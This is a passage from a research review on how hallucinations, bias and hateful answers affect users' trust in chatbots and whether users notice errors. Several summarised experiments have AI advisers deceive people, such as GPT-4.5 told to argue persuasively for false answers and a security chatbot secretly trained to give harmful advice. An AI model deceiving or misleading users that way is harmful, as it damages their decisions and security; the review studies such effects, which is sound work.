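The paper's discussion emphasises the longer route, but the shorter one is more than ten times as strong, so most of the lost trust didn't depend on the students finding the itinerary less useful. Apart from these routes, the errors had no statistically reliable effect on willingness, which suggests that they matter mainly because they lower trust. This is tentative because the students answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who had already decided against the itinerary might have rated it less trustworthy for that reason.

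In the second experiment, 241 students saw the screenshots and then read a message about a friend who had planned a trip with ChatGPT. In one version, the friend found the restaurant closed and had trouble with the transport directions, while in the other the trip went smoothly. Willingness to follow the advice averaged 3.33 out of 7 after the trip with problems and 4.94 after the smooth one. It was lowest among students who had seen the errors and then read about the trip with problems.

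Rejón-Guardia and colleagues conclude that visible consequences make the damage from a hallucination much worse, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They call the combined effect of errors and outcomes significant, although its p-value was 0.183 and the usual threshold is 0.05. They also give no separate result for students who saw a correct itinerary and then read about a ruined evening. Without that result, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the hallucination rather than the bad trip. A closed restaurant would put people off an itinerary even if it had been open when the chatbot recommended it.

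The underlying idea remains plausible. An error that spoils an evening is easier to remember than a harmless one, and people may treat it as better evidence of what the chatbot is like. But this is a poor way to judge a chatbot's reliability. If a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a restaurant, it has made the same mistake whether or not the restaurant is open when the user arrives, but a user who finds it open will learn less from the mistake than one who finds it closed.

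This may help explain why Zhan and colleagues' interviewees were so calm. None of the 12 had suffered serious consequences from a misleading answer, although most either knew people who had or worried about what might happen to others.

### Deciding whose fault it was

A user's explanation for an error affects how far the loss of trust spreads. Nine of the 12 interviewees said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive anyone on purpose, because it has no consciousness. One, an engineer, said, "I take it as incompetence." That view needn't stop him from trusting ChatGPT with other kinds of tasks.

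Users who blame themselves may not lose any trust in the chatbot. Four interviewees accepted some of the responsibility, including a chef who said there was "nothing wrong with the machine" and blamed her difficulties on her own lack of knowledge. In the larger survey, though, only 10% held users responsible. About half (50.45%) named ChatGPT's designers, and 21% named ChatGPT itself. Blaming the designers could lead users to distrust everything the company makes, but the survey didn't test this.

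When a chatbot misreports the news, users can also blame the outlet that it cites. The BBC asked 2,000 British adults about this, and Ponsford quotes the results:

| Who should be responsible? | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|
| AI providers should ensure that answers are accurate and of good quality | 36% |
| Government or regulators should set and enforce the rules | 31% |
| News providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name | 23% |
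| The news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news | 35% |

The last two rows describe much the same opinion, but their figures are 23% and 35%. The BBC says the 35% "instinctively agree", and people often agree with statements they wouldn't have come up with themselves. Even the lower figure is striking, because it concerns errors the AI introduced when summarising the outlet's work.

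The BBC concludes from these answers that an error in an AI summary can damage confidence in the outlet named beside it. That may well be true, and the BBC has good reason to worry, since it is one of the outlets that chatbots cite most prominently in Britain. If people do blame the outlet, the chatbot keeps some trust that it should have lost. But the survey asked who should be responsible, and didn't measure anyone's trust in the BBC before and after reading a faulty summary. General trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), but this doesn't settle the matter because chatbots are only one of many possible causes.

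### Narrowing trust or withdrawing it

Some users respond to hallucinations by trusting chatbots with some questions and not with others. Ryser and colleagues call this "trust according to relevance", where relevance means how much depends on the answer. One respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70–80% trust when the answer had to be correct. Another relied on ChatGPT for everyday questions and purchases, but would never trust it on important matters they knew nothing about. Only 11% of respondents described adjusting their trust this way. A quarter described considering the consequences of an error when deciding whether to check an answer. In the ChatGPT interviews, 9 of 11 people said they decide whether to check based on how important the task is.

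Taken literally, the first respondent's figures make little sense, because a chatbot doesn't become more accurate when nothing depends on its answer. They make more sense as a description of when the respondent is willing to go without checking. A sensible rule for that is:

Check the answer if (chance that it is wrong) × (cost of acting on a wrong answer) > (cost of checking)

Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals any error. A user who thinks 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong should check whenever a mistake would waste more than 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 minutes. If she then catches several hallucinations and raises her estimate to 20%, she should check whenever a mistake would waste more than 2 ÷ 0.20 = 10 minutes. She still won't check trivia, and she was already checking anything to do with her health, but she will now check questions in between, such as train times.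 Although her opinion of the chatbot has fallen equally for every subject, her behaviour looks as if she has lost trust in it only on the more important ones.

Hallucinations don't necessarily teach users which questions a chatbot gets wrong. A user who responds to them by being more careful when the stakes are high has learned that errors are more common than she thought, and she is right to protect herself where an error would do the most harm. To know where errors are more likely, she would need what Lee and See call resolution. She would expect different error rates for citations and grammar, for example, regardless of how much depends on the answer.

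Some users do seem to learn this. Eight of the people Zhan and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT less for the task on which it had misled them. Six trusted it more in some domains than in others, for instance with language but not with politics. One student said that as her trust falls, she tries to "steer clear of using it for tasks where it's not doing great". But the study interviewed only 12 people, in January and February 2024, and the weaknesses they learned about have changed since. Several complained that ChatGPT knew nothing about recent events. A user who has not checked this since would now distrust chatbots on the wrong tasks.

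Ryser and colleagues also found that some people who said they always verify ChatGPT's output admitted to accepting its summaries uncritically. Summaries can contain invented details too, and checking one properly means reading the original, which is the work the user was trying to avoid. These people's checking habits may depend as much on how tedious checking is as on where errors are likely.

Experiments have not confirmed that people are more careful when more is at stake. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people deal with AI advice, most of which involved errors. They separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it) from reliance, because a sceptical user may not check, and one who checks may still miss the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance,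 but few measured scepticism directly. None compared high-risk topics with low-risk ones in the same experiment. A study that gave everyone medical questions can't show whether they would have been less careful with recipes. The evidence that people adjust their trust to the stakes therefore comes from what users say about themselves.

Hallucinations destroy trust in only a minority of users. These include some of the 31% who reported a significant loss of trust in the German-language survey, especially those who had just discovered that hallucinations exist. One respondent wrote that every answer AI had ever given now made them feel insecure. This discovery casts doubt on past answers as well as future ones, but a person can make it only once. If the size of the loss depends on surprise, large losses should become rarer as more people learn that chatbots make things up. In the ChatGPT interviews,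 one man's trust had held up partly because he had never expected the answers to be completely right.

Trust can even rise despite errors. Four interviewees trusted ChatGPT less after inaccurate or limited answers, but three others came to trust it more once they saw its advantages, and two of those three had started with little trust. All three had met misleading answers, and the interviewees in general described becoming more cautious. A lecturer can find ChatGPT more useful than she expected and still learn that she has to check its solutions. The three trusted it more because, in their case, its benefits outweighed the errors.

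Checking a chatbot's answers takes effort, which can drive people away even when they don't feel betrayed. Survey participants who checked every answer were inclined to cut back on ChatGPT, while those who checked only sometimes tended to keep using it. The constant checkers may have trusted it least to begin with. But several interviewees ended up comparing ChatGPT's answers with Google's, and a user who has to do that every time might as well start with Google. One retired man who had tried ChatGPT with enthusiasm went back to Google.

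## Do biased or hateful answers cost more trust than false ones?

Researchers haven't shown that biased answers reduce trust in a chatbot more than false ones do. In the most direct comparison, a sexist career suggestion reduced trust about as much as an invented citation. But people disagree about how serious bias is, and their reactions depend largely on whether it works against them. There are too few experiments on hateful answers to say how they compare.

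### A stereotype, a fake citation and a wrong time

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would suggest the same to a boy. In another, she asks for research on mindfulness and gets a reference to an article that doesn't exist. In the third, the chatbot gives the wrong time for a booking, apparently because it mixed up time zones. At the end of each conversation, the chatbot apologises and gives a better answer, and Alice is satisfied.

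The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that such a mistake would make them angry, that they would stop using the chatbot, and that they would trust it to answer correctly next time. They also explained their reactions in their own words.

| | Stereotyped advice | Made-up citation | Wrong booking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and intention to quit (mean, from 1 to 7) | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.43 |
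| Comments calling it a minor error | 40% | None reported | 18% |
| Comments calling it a major error | 19% | 8% | 9% |

The differences in the first row are small enough to be due to chance. All three means are below the midpoint of 4, so the average participant wasn't especially angry about any of these mistakes. But trust in the next answer was higher after the wrong booking time than after the stereotype or the made-up citation, with no reliable difference between those two. The paper's discussion describes the citation as the mistake most likely to drive people away, but its figures don't justify ranking it above the stereotype.

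If failures of integrity reduce trust more than failures of competence, the stereotype should have reduced trust the most. It didn't, but this is a weak test of the prediction because the trust question was about whether the chatbot would be *correct* next time, which is mainly a matter of competence. A mother might expect correct answers from a chatbot and still doubt that it would treat her daughter fairly, and the question wouldn't have measured that doubt.

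Participants may also have seen the invented citation as something worse than a lack of ability. One contrasted mixing up a time zone with "making an entirely fictional article up". If so, the two mistakes that reduced trust more were the ones that cast doubt on the chatbot's honesty or fairness. But the third mistake, a wrong booking time, is also easier to understand and fix. With only one example of each kind of mistake, the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

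A fair comparison needs failures that are equally severe. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022), a study of trust in robots, uses a game in which the robot's moral and performance failures have the same effect on the player's score and the team's. Chatbot errors have no such shared score, so nobody knows how many invented citations are as bad as one sexist career suggestion. Which does more damage might depend on how insulting the suggestion is, or on whether the citation ends up in a court filing.

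Participants also disagreed about whether the stereotype was wrong at all, which the averages don't show. One thought that Alice seemed "overly sensitive", while another saw "pretty blatant sexism" in the programming and would be far less likely to trust the chatbot. Comments calling the mistake major and comments calling it minor were both about twice as common for the stereotype as for either of the other mistakes. The anger ratings don't show the same division, since they varied about as much for the wrong booking time as for the stereotype. Still, if the comments are a good guide, bias reduces many users' trust only a little but a minority's a great deal.

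### Apologising for a stereotype

Participants also chose between pairs of apologies for each mistake. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry" and the correction. An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged the harm it could do. For the wrong booking time, people liked the explanatory apology best and the rote one least. For the stereotype, they preferred the empathic apology to the other two, and the explanatory apology did no better than the rote one. For the made-up citation, they had no clear preference.

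According to the explanation, the stereotype came from historical stereotypes and societal biases in the chatbot's training data. Some participants took this as an excuse. We would expect that reaction from people who saw the stereotype as a moral failure, since knowing the cause of unfair treatment doesn't make it fairer. An explanation is more useful for an error such as a wrong booking time, because it helps the user judge whether the error will happen again.

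The wording may also have mattered, because the explanatory apology repeated the assumption that a woman would be interested in teaching, while the empathic one didn't. Some people disliked the empathic apology too, calling it "emotionally woke". Ashktorab and colleagues asked which apology people preferred, so their results don't show whether any apology restored trust.

### Doubting its morals but not its skill

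The prediction that biased answers damage trust more than false ones comes from research on how people judge one another. *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) cites work finding that people give bad acts more weight than good ones when judging integrity, but give good performances more weight than bad ones when judging ability. A treasurer who steals once is considered a thief despite years of honest accounts, while an archer who hits a distant target has shown some skill even if her other shots miss. By the same reasoning, one racist answer should damage trust in a chatbot more than one wrong date.

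Testing this properly requires measuring moral trust and performance trust separately. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) did this for a humanoid robot, using the Multidimensional Measure of Trust. Moral trust fell significantly after the robot broke people's trust. Performance trust did not, but the result only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), and technical problems had cut the sample from 24 people to 14.

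In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of trust in ChatGPT. In 2024, they interviewed nine non-binary or transgender people, eight women and eight men, and showed them stories ChatGPT had written about a man, a woman, a non-binary person or "a person" doing ordinary things like buying a car or applying for jobs.

People reacted differently to the same stories. Several non-binary and transgender participants found the non-binary characters condescending or stereotyped, and one objected that ChatGPT had reduced a person's identity to a struggle. Some women were uncomfortable with female characters who were emotional or hesitant. Men tended to find those stories unobjectionable, and some thought them close to perfect. Participants rarely took outright offence, though a few non-binary and transgender participants did.

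The groups also differed in how much they trusted ChatGPT:

| | Trust in its performance | Trust in its morals |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Highest | Highest |
| Non-binary and transgender people | Higher than women's | About the same as women's |
| Women | Lowest | About the same as non-binary and transgender people's |

The middle row suggests that people can think a chatbot is capable without thinking it is moral. Participants as a whole also rated ChatGPT higher on performance than on morals. But each group had only eight or nine people, so a few unusual participants could have produced the differences between groups.

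Trust fell after the interview, but Gaba and colleagues caution against concluding that thinking about bias reduces trust. Participants may have given the ratings they thought the interviewers wanted. The interviewers had also asked them to recall times when ChatGPT was wrong, so any real loss of trust might have come from remembering those errors.

The fall was largest among people who already knew a moderate amount about bias in language models. They lowered their ratings of both morals and performance, while people who knew very little or a great deal hardly changed theirs. The researchers suggest that the middle group knew enough to recognise bias but not enough to put it in context. Alternatively, the best-informed people may have already taken bias into account, much as users who expect hallucinations lose less trust when they encounter one. Consistent with this, participants who knew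 more about bias trusted ChatGPT less overall.

Even in an interview largely about bias, people mostly gave practical reasons for not trusting ChatGPT with something important. Seventeen of the 25 were reluctant to recommend it to a doctor who was unsure of a diagnosis. Typical reasons were that the matter was too serious and that a chatbot can't examine a rash. Asked what they would consult on a game show with money at stake, 13 chose search engines, books or online communities, largely because they considered ChatGPT unreliable and the others easier to verify. These are doubts about competence, but diagnosis and general knowledge don't obviously call for fairness between men and women. The answers might have been different if the researchers had asked about screening job applicants.

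### Bias against one's own side

Politics provides larger experiments, and they show that people react much more to bias against their own side than to bias in general. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up. Beforehand, the researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three messages about ChatGPT, or none:

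| What people read first | Average move towards the economists' view (on a scale from 0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| AI systems may be biased, with no direction given | About the same |
| ChatGPT's training data favours the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus details linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 |

The strongest message reduced persuasion by 28%, from 1.20 to 0.86. The general message, a warning not to treat AI as a definitive source on contested issues, had almost no effect. So people resisted because they heard that the chatbot was biased against *them*. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

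These people hadn't caught ChatGPT giving a biased answer. It had the same instructions in every group, so the messages changed what people believed about it rather than how it behaved. If the economists are right, this was undertrust, because people rejected sound arguments based on who seemed to be making them. They stayed engaged while doing so, and those who read the strongest message wrote and argued more.

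The same message also lowered people's general trust in AI chatbots, but only by a tenth of a standard deviation, roughly enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of trust to the 46th. In theory, doubts about values should spread from one subject to others, but here they spread only a little. This is at most weak evidence against the theory, because a short message about ChatGPT's training data is much milder than a run of hostile answers, and the trust question was about reliable information rather than fairness.

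People also see political slant without being warned about it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, though Republicans saw a stronger one. People rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, followed by those from Elon Musk's xAI, which promotes its commitment to unbiased answers.

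The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral position. When asked whether to keep the death penalty, for example, one of Google's models gave strong arguments for both sides. People were more likely to trust such answers and to consider using the model that gave them. This is the best evidence that reducing *perceived* political bias increases trust. It doesn't show that the neutral answers were more trustworthy, since, as Harrison notes, an answer may seem neutral but be inaccurate, or seem slanted but be accurate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking of companies may have changed.

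Bias can increase trust when it favours the user's side. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* (Messer, 2025) reports three experiments with 513 people. Participants accepted and relied on AI more when they thought its slant matched their own politics, which they took as a sign that the AI was objective. They were also more willing to give such an AI access to sensitive functions on their phones and to support its use in approving loans.

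Trust based on shared values can spread well beyond the subject that prompted it. People who agree with a system's political opinions may trust it to assess a borrower, even though those opinions are no evidence that it can. And because people judge integrity by their own principles, partisans may see more of it in a chatbot that shares their slant than in a neutral one.

A factual error such as a wrong opening time is a nuisance to everyone, but a biased answer can please one group and alienate another. If an experiment reports only the average effect of bias on trust, the result may therefore depend more on who took part than on how harmful the bias was. For example, the average effect is zero if half the participants gain trust and the other half lose the same amount.

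The same question arises with gender and race. Utz (2024), in *How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings*, notes that people generally reject discrimination by algorithms but sometimes favour the fairness rule that benefits them. People may also be quicker to see bias that harms their own group. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, tested this in three experiments with 769 people, using a facial emotion recognition prototype rather than a chatbot. Some participants saw training data in which the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black.

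Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed nothing wrong. They typically began to see bias only when the system made biased mistakes, such as classifying white people's emotions correctly but not Black people's. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

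These experiments measured whether people saw bias, not whether they lost trust. They do suggest that disclosing a model's training data would barely change most people's trust, even if the data were badly skewed. Chatbot users rarely see that data, so they have to judge from the answers, and a single answer often gives them little evidence of whether the chatbot is biased. If a chatbot suggests nursing to a woman, she can't see what it would have suggested to a man unless she asks.

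### Hateful answers

Few experiments have shown people hateful chatbot answers and measured their trust. Researchers may well be reluctant to expose participants to abuse. The survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, since few of its participants expected offensive language.

The closest thing to a test is part of a study about detecting abusive replies automatically. Zhang, Ren and de Rijke (2020), in *Detecting and Classifying Malevolent Dialogue Responses*, asked 30 people who had used chatbots to read descriptions and examples of 17 kinds of bad reply, including insults, threats and stereotypes such as "Women are not professional". Participants then rated four possible reactions to each kind:

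| Reaction | Kinds of reply for which people agreed |
|---|---|
| I would not continue the conversation | 17 of 17 |
| I would not use the chatbot again | 17 of 17 |
| It would cause me discomfort | 15 of 17 |
| The chatbot is not credible | 13 of 17 |

The four kinds that didn't clearly damage credibility were indifference, arrogance, hostility to authority, and irrational fear of a particular group, such as a chatbot saying it was scared of migrants taking "our job". On the whole, participants neither agreed nor disagreed that such a chatbot lacked credibility, but they agreed that they wouldn't use it again. Hateful answers may therefore drive some people away without making them doubt the chatbot's facts.

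This may be why it is hard to say how much hateful answers reduce trust. If researchers ask users only whether they still expect correct answers, they could find little change even if most of those users have decided to stop using the chatbot. Asking only whether they would use it again could show a large effect, which researchers might wrongly attribute to users doubting its answers rather than being disgusted by them.

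The study by Zhang and colleagues can't show whether hate reduces trust more than falsehood does, because none of its 17 categories was an ordinary factual mistake. Participants also rated kinds of reply in the abstract, and it is easier to say one would abandon a chatbot over an insult than to do it when the chatbot holds months of one's work. The study predates ChatGPT, so its participants were thinking of much less capable programs, which they could give up easily. Public cases of hateful chatbots involve real users and real abuse, but they have no comparison group of users who received only false answers.

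### Can a program betray anyone?

The prediction that biased answers damage trust more than false ones assumes that users see bias as a sign of bad values, but many users don't think a program has values. When Ashktorab's team asked whether chatbots are responsible for what they do, 39% of participants said in effect that chatbots are just code. About 31% pointed to the people who build and use them, and 30% described them as machines without consciousness. One participant called chatbots "nothing more than an elaborate set of code". Someone who thinks this way would see a chatbot that steers girls towards nursing as faulty rather than sexist, and its bias as a failure of competence.

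Research on hiring supports this objection. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues) found in eight studies that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by gender than when a person did. The manuscript version, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination*, attributes this to a belief that machines lack the motivation to be prejudiced. If many chatbot users believe this, it could explain why the stereotype in the Alice experiment did no more damage than the fake citation.

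But people can distrust a chatbot without being outraged by it, just as they stop using faulty scales without being outraged by them. Someone who regards bias as a technical fault may trust the chatbot less because she expects the fault to recur with every user. Her distrust would be narrower than the theory predicts for an integrity failure, because she would doubt the chatbot on careers and references but not on chemistry.

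Users can also look for bad values in the people who made the program. In another of Bigman's studies, a discriminatory hiring algorithm outraged people more when its creators were male programmers at a company known for sexism. A user who thinks that ChatGPT has no motives may still have a firm opinion about OpenAI's, and the messages that linked the company's chief executive to the other party relied on such opinions. But adding those details to the claim about training data reduced persuasion by 28%, compared with 23% for the claim alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

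## Do users notice when a chatbot is wrong or biased?

Users mostly miss a chatbot's errors unless they already know the answer or learn it elsewhere. How much they check varies from nearly everything to nearly nothing. People who go looking for a chatbot's faults tend to trust it more afterward, even if they find some. Because most failures are hard to see, people judge a chatbot by more visible traits, such as how fluent, friendly and agreeable it is.

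### Four wrong answers in a row

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with predictions registered in advance, on whether people learn to ignore a bad adviser. Each participant first answered 30 questions with two possible answers and rated their confidence in each. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half the size it will have on day 10. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting. Participants got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

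Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was true. Participants knew the adviser might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did:

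| Who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation | Adviser right in all four earlier conversations | Right in two | Right in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their own answer, learned the correct answers (123 people) | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of their own answer, never learned them (128 people) | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure of their own answer and right, learned the correct answers (106 people) | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
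| Sure of their own answer and right, never learned them (97 people) | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments, and the last two from a third, in which people were randomly assigned to learn the correct answers or not. People who learned them followed the adviser that had always been right 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong all four times 21% of the time. Among people who didn't learn them, the adviser that had always been wrong persuaded 48% and the one that had always been right persuaded 38%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

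The 67% is also bad news, because the fifth question in that experiment was always the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always arguing for a falsehood. Two thirds of the people who had seen it get four questions right gave up a correct answer on its advice, although participants had been 95% sure of these answers on average. Learning the correct answers protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, but seems to have made them more likely to believe a good adviser when it made a mistake.

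The 61% in the first row needs a different caution. These participants had an average confidence of only 21% before the fifth conversation, and people who are nearly guessing may switch answers for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues estimate how often that would happen:

Chance of switching anyway = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2 = (1 − 0.21) ÷ 2 ≈ 40%

The adviser did about 21 points better than chance, even though these people had just seen it give four wrong answers. They had noticed the errors, and they rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7. But they didn't know the answer themselves, and the adviser gave an argument for its answer.

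People who never learned the correct answers resisted some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 48% of the time if it was false. Yet those who had heard only falsehoods were no warier by the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people can be sure enough of an answer to stick to it without being sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

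Knowing the subject helps somewhat. Combining the experiments, the researchers estimate that among people who were 90% sure of their answer, arguments for the truth succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than arguments for a falsehood. Among people who were 50% sure, the gap was about one point. Most people don't ask a chatbot about things they are 90% sure of. When participants were that sure, they were still wrong 45% of the time, though the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. People who considered themselves expert in physics or logic were no harder to persuade than anyone else, while those who enjoy thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

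In some ways this test was harder than everyday use. A model told to deceive probably argues for a falsehood more convincingly than a chatbot that has made a mistake, and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. But the model was wrong four times out of four. That is a far worse record than any popular chatbot has on ordinary questions, and it should have been easier to spot.

### Bad advice that sounds sensible

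Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, used a practical task instead of a quiz. They asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with help from what they described as a new security chatbot. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters, turning off the automatic screen lock or running several antivirus programs at once. They recorded what participants did on the laptop.

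Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and screen locks, which clashed with what they knew. They generally accepted the antivirus advice because the chatbot's justification, that one program may catch a virus another misses, matched what they already believed. Prior knowledge can therefore help people catch errors that contradict it, but they will probably accept an error that fits a misconception they already hold.

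The quotation in the paper's title shows that not everyone who followed the advice trusted it. The instructions asked participants to choose a password "based on the advice of the AI chatbot", so some may have recognised that the advice was bad but followed it because the researchers seemed to want them to. Participants also could not search the web. There were only 15 of them, so the split between those who complied and those who refused could easily differ in another group.

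### Who checks, and what checking catches

Outside a laboratory, most people can check what a chatbot tells them, and many say they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Seventy per cent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time.

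In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button for searching the web. Three of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could consult any source and earned a small bonus for accuracy. They also agreed to install a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened.

About 72% opened at least one other source, which is close to what Americans say about themselves. But their habits were extreme. For all six questions, 82 people consulted something other than an AI tool, while 63 never did so, leaving only 54 in between. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked. So most of them weren't spotting a suspicious answer and then looking it up. They had a policy, and it depended heavily on how much they trusted chatbots in general. (The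 researchers asked about trust after the questions, however, so people who had just caught the chatbot out may have lowered their ratings.)

Trusting the chatbot made people more accurate when it was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Feeling familiar with the topic also made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing more about AI and chatbots helped them reject wrong answers, though it didn't make them check answers more often.

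More surprisingly, people who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This is probably largely because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which the web is misleading, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in 2001, but many pages credit Asian elephants, which passed the test in a better-known study five years later. Someone who checked the chatbot's answer of "elephants" could easily find a page that supported it.

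The result therefore applies to errors that chatbots pick up from the web. A search is much better at exposing a pure invention, such as a court case that appears in no database. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but not specifically on the questions where they consulted those tools more. They may have been better at this sort of quiz.

These 199 people also knew that the researchers were recording their browsing, and many others quit the survey when they learned they would have to install the extension. Those who stayed may check chatbots' answers less outside the study than they did during it.

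### Looking for faults and finding reassurance

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 Americans to check whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants could ask it anything and flag whatever bothered them. They had 551 conversations, about two each.

Most users tested the chatbot on subjects from their everyday use, and they often did not find the problems they expected. Afterwards they considered it more trustworthy, whether or not they had found any problems. People who thought well of it beforehand were also less likely to flag problems.

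Ordinary users worry about the right problems but aren't well equipped to find them, according to researchers whose study is described in the University of Maryland article *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*. The article says many participants treated the session as a personal audit and asked trick questions. They often looked for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or a willingness to explain something illegal. Subtler faults, such as implicit bias and manipulation, are harder to find this way.

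Anyone can tell from a single answer that a chatbot has failed if it gives out a recipe for a bomb. Bias often shows up only when a user compares many answers, such as reference letters for men and for women. Rare errors are hard to find because a user may not ask enough questions to encounter one. If one answer in 50 is seriously wrong, a user who asks ten questions has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of seeing no such answer.

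Some increase in trust is reasonable when a test finds nothing, but it should usually be small. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong or 1%. She then asks five questions and gets five good answers:

Chance that it is the worse chatbot = 0.9⁵ ÷ (0.9⁵ + 0.99⁵) = 0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.95) ≈ 38%

Her estimate has fallen from 50% to 38%, and even that assumes she would recognise a wrong answer. Increased trust is harder to justify among people who did find problems, although some of them may have expected much worse.

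Tolsdorf and colleagues attribute the rise in trust mainly to people judging the chatbot by its performance and usefulness. They also think users see its answers as deliberate and reasoned rather than probabilistic. But everyone in the study was both using and testing the chatbot, so a few helpful conversations might have raised their trust just as much if nobody had mentioned problems. Either way, a company that invites the public to test its chatbot may gain trust without making it any safer.

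### What people judge by instead

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* argues that people often trust chatbots because of how designers have shaped the interaction, rather than because the chatbots have proved trustworthy. The Maryland article gives the examples of a professional tone, fast answers and the mere presence of citations, all of which can accompany a false answer.

People also like a chatbot to do what they ask. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners who used ChatGPT to make charts rated their confidence in the results at 3.73 out of 5, although many of the charts had serious problems. They trusted ChatGPT partly because its charts looked clear and partly because it seemed to follow instructions. But following instructions sometimes caused problems. ChatGPT recognised a problem in only eight of the 32 requests that the researchers considered faulty or ambiguous, and it didn't flag any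 of the 42 poor charts. An expert would have objected to some of those requests, but a beginner might have found that less helpful.

In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants had a conversation with an adviser who argued for a wrong answer, while others only saw a message presenting a wrong answer as correct. In the final round, 42% of those who had a conversation switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who only saw the message, so the extra persuasion came from the conversation itself.

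The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer model, with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice learned the correct answer after each conversation. Across all conversations, including those in which adviser and participant agreed from the start, people ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. The gap was widest after an adviser had a perfect record, when GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the fifth conversation and humans persuaded 51%.

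This doesn't mean that people would rather believe an AI than a person. Participants didn't know in advance which kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those with GPT-5 guessed that it was AI. The human advisers were other participants, not experts, and often had to defend an answer they hadn't chosen. Even when defending the truth, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One explained that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity", an error that a physics teacher would presumably have avoided.

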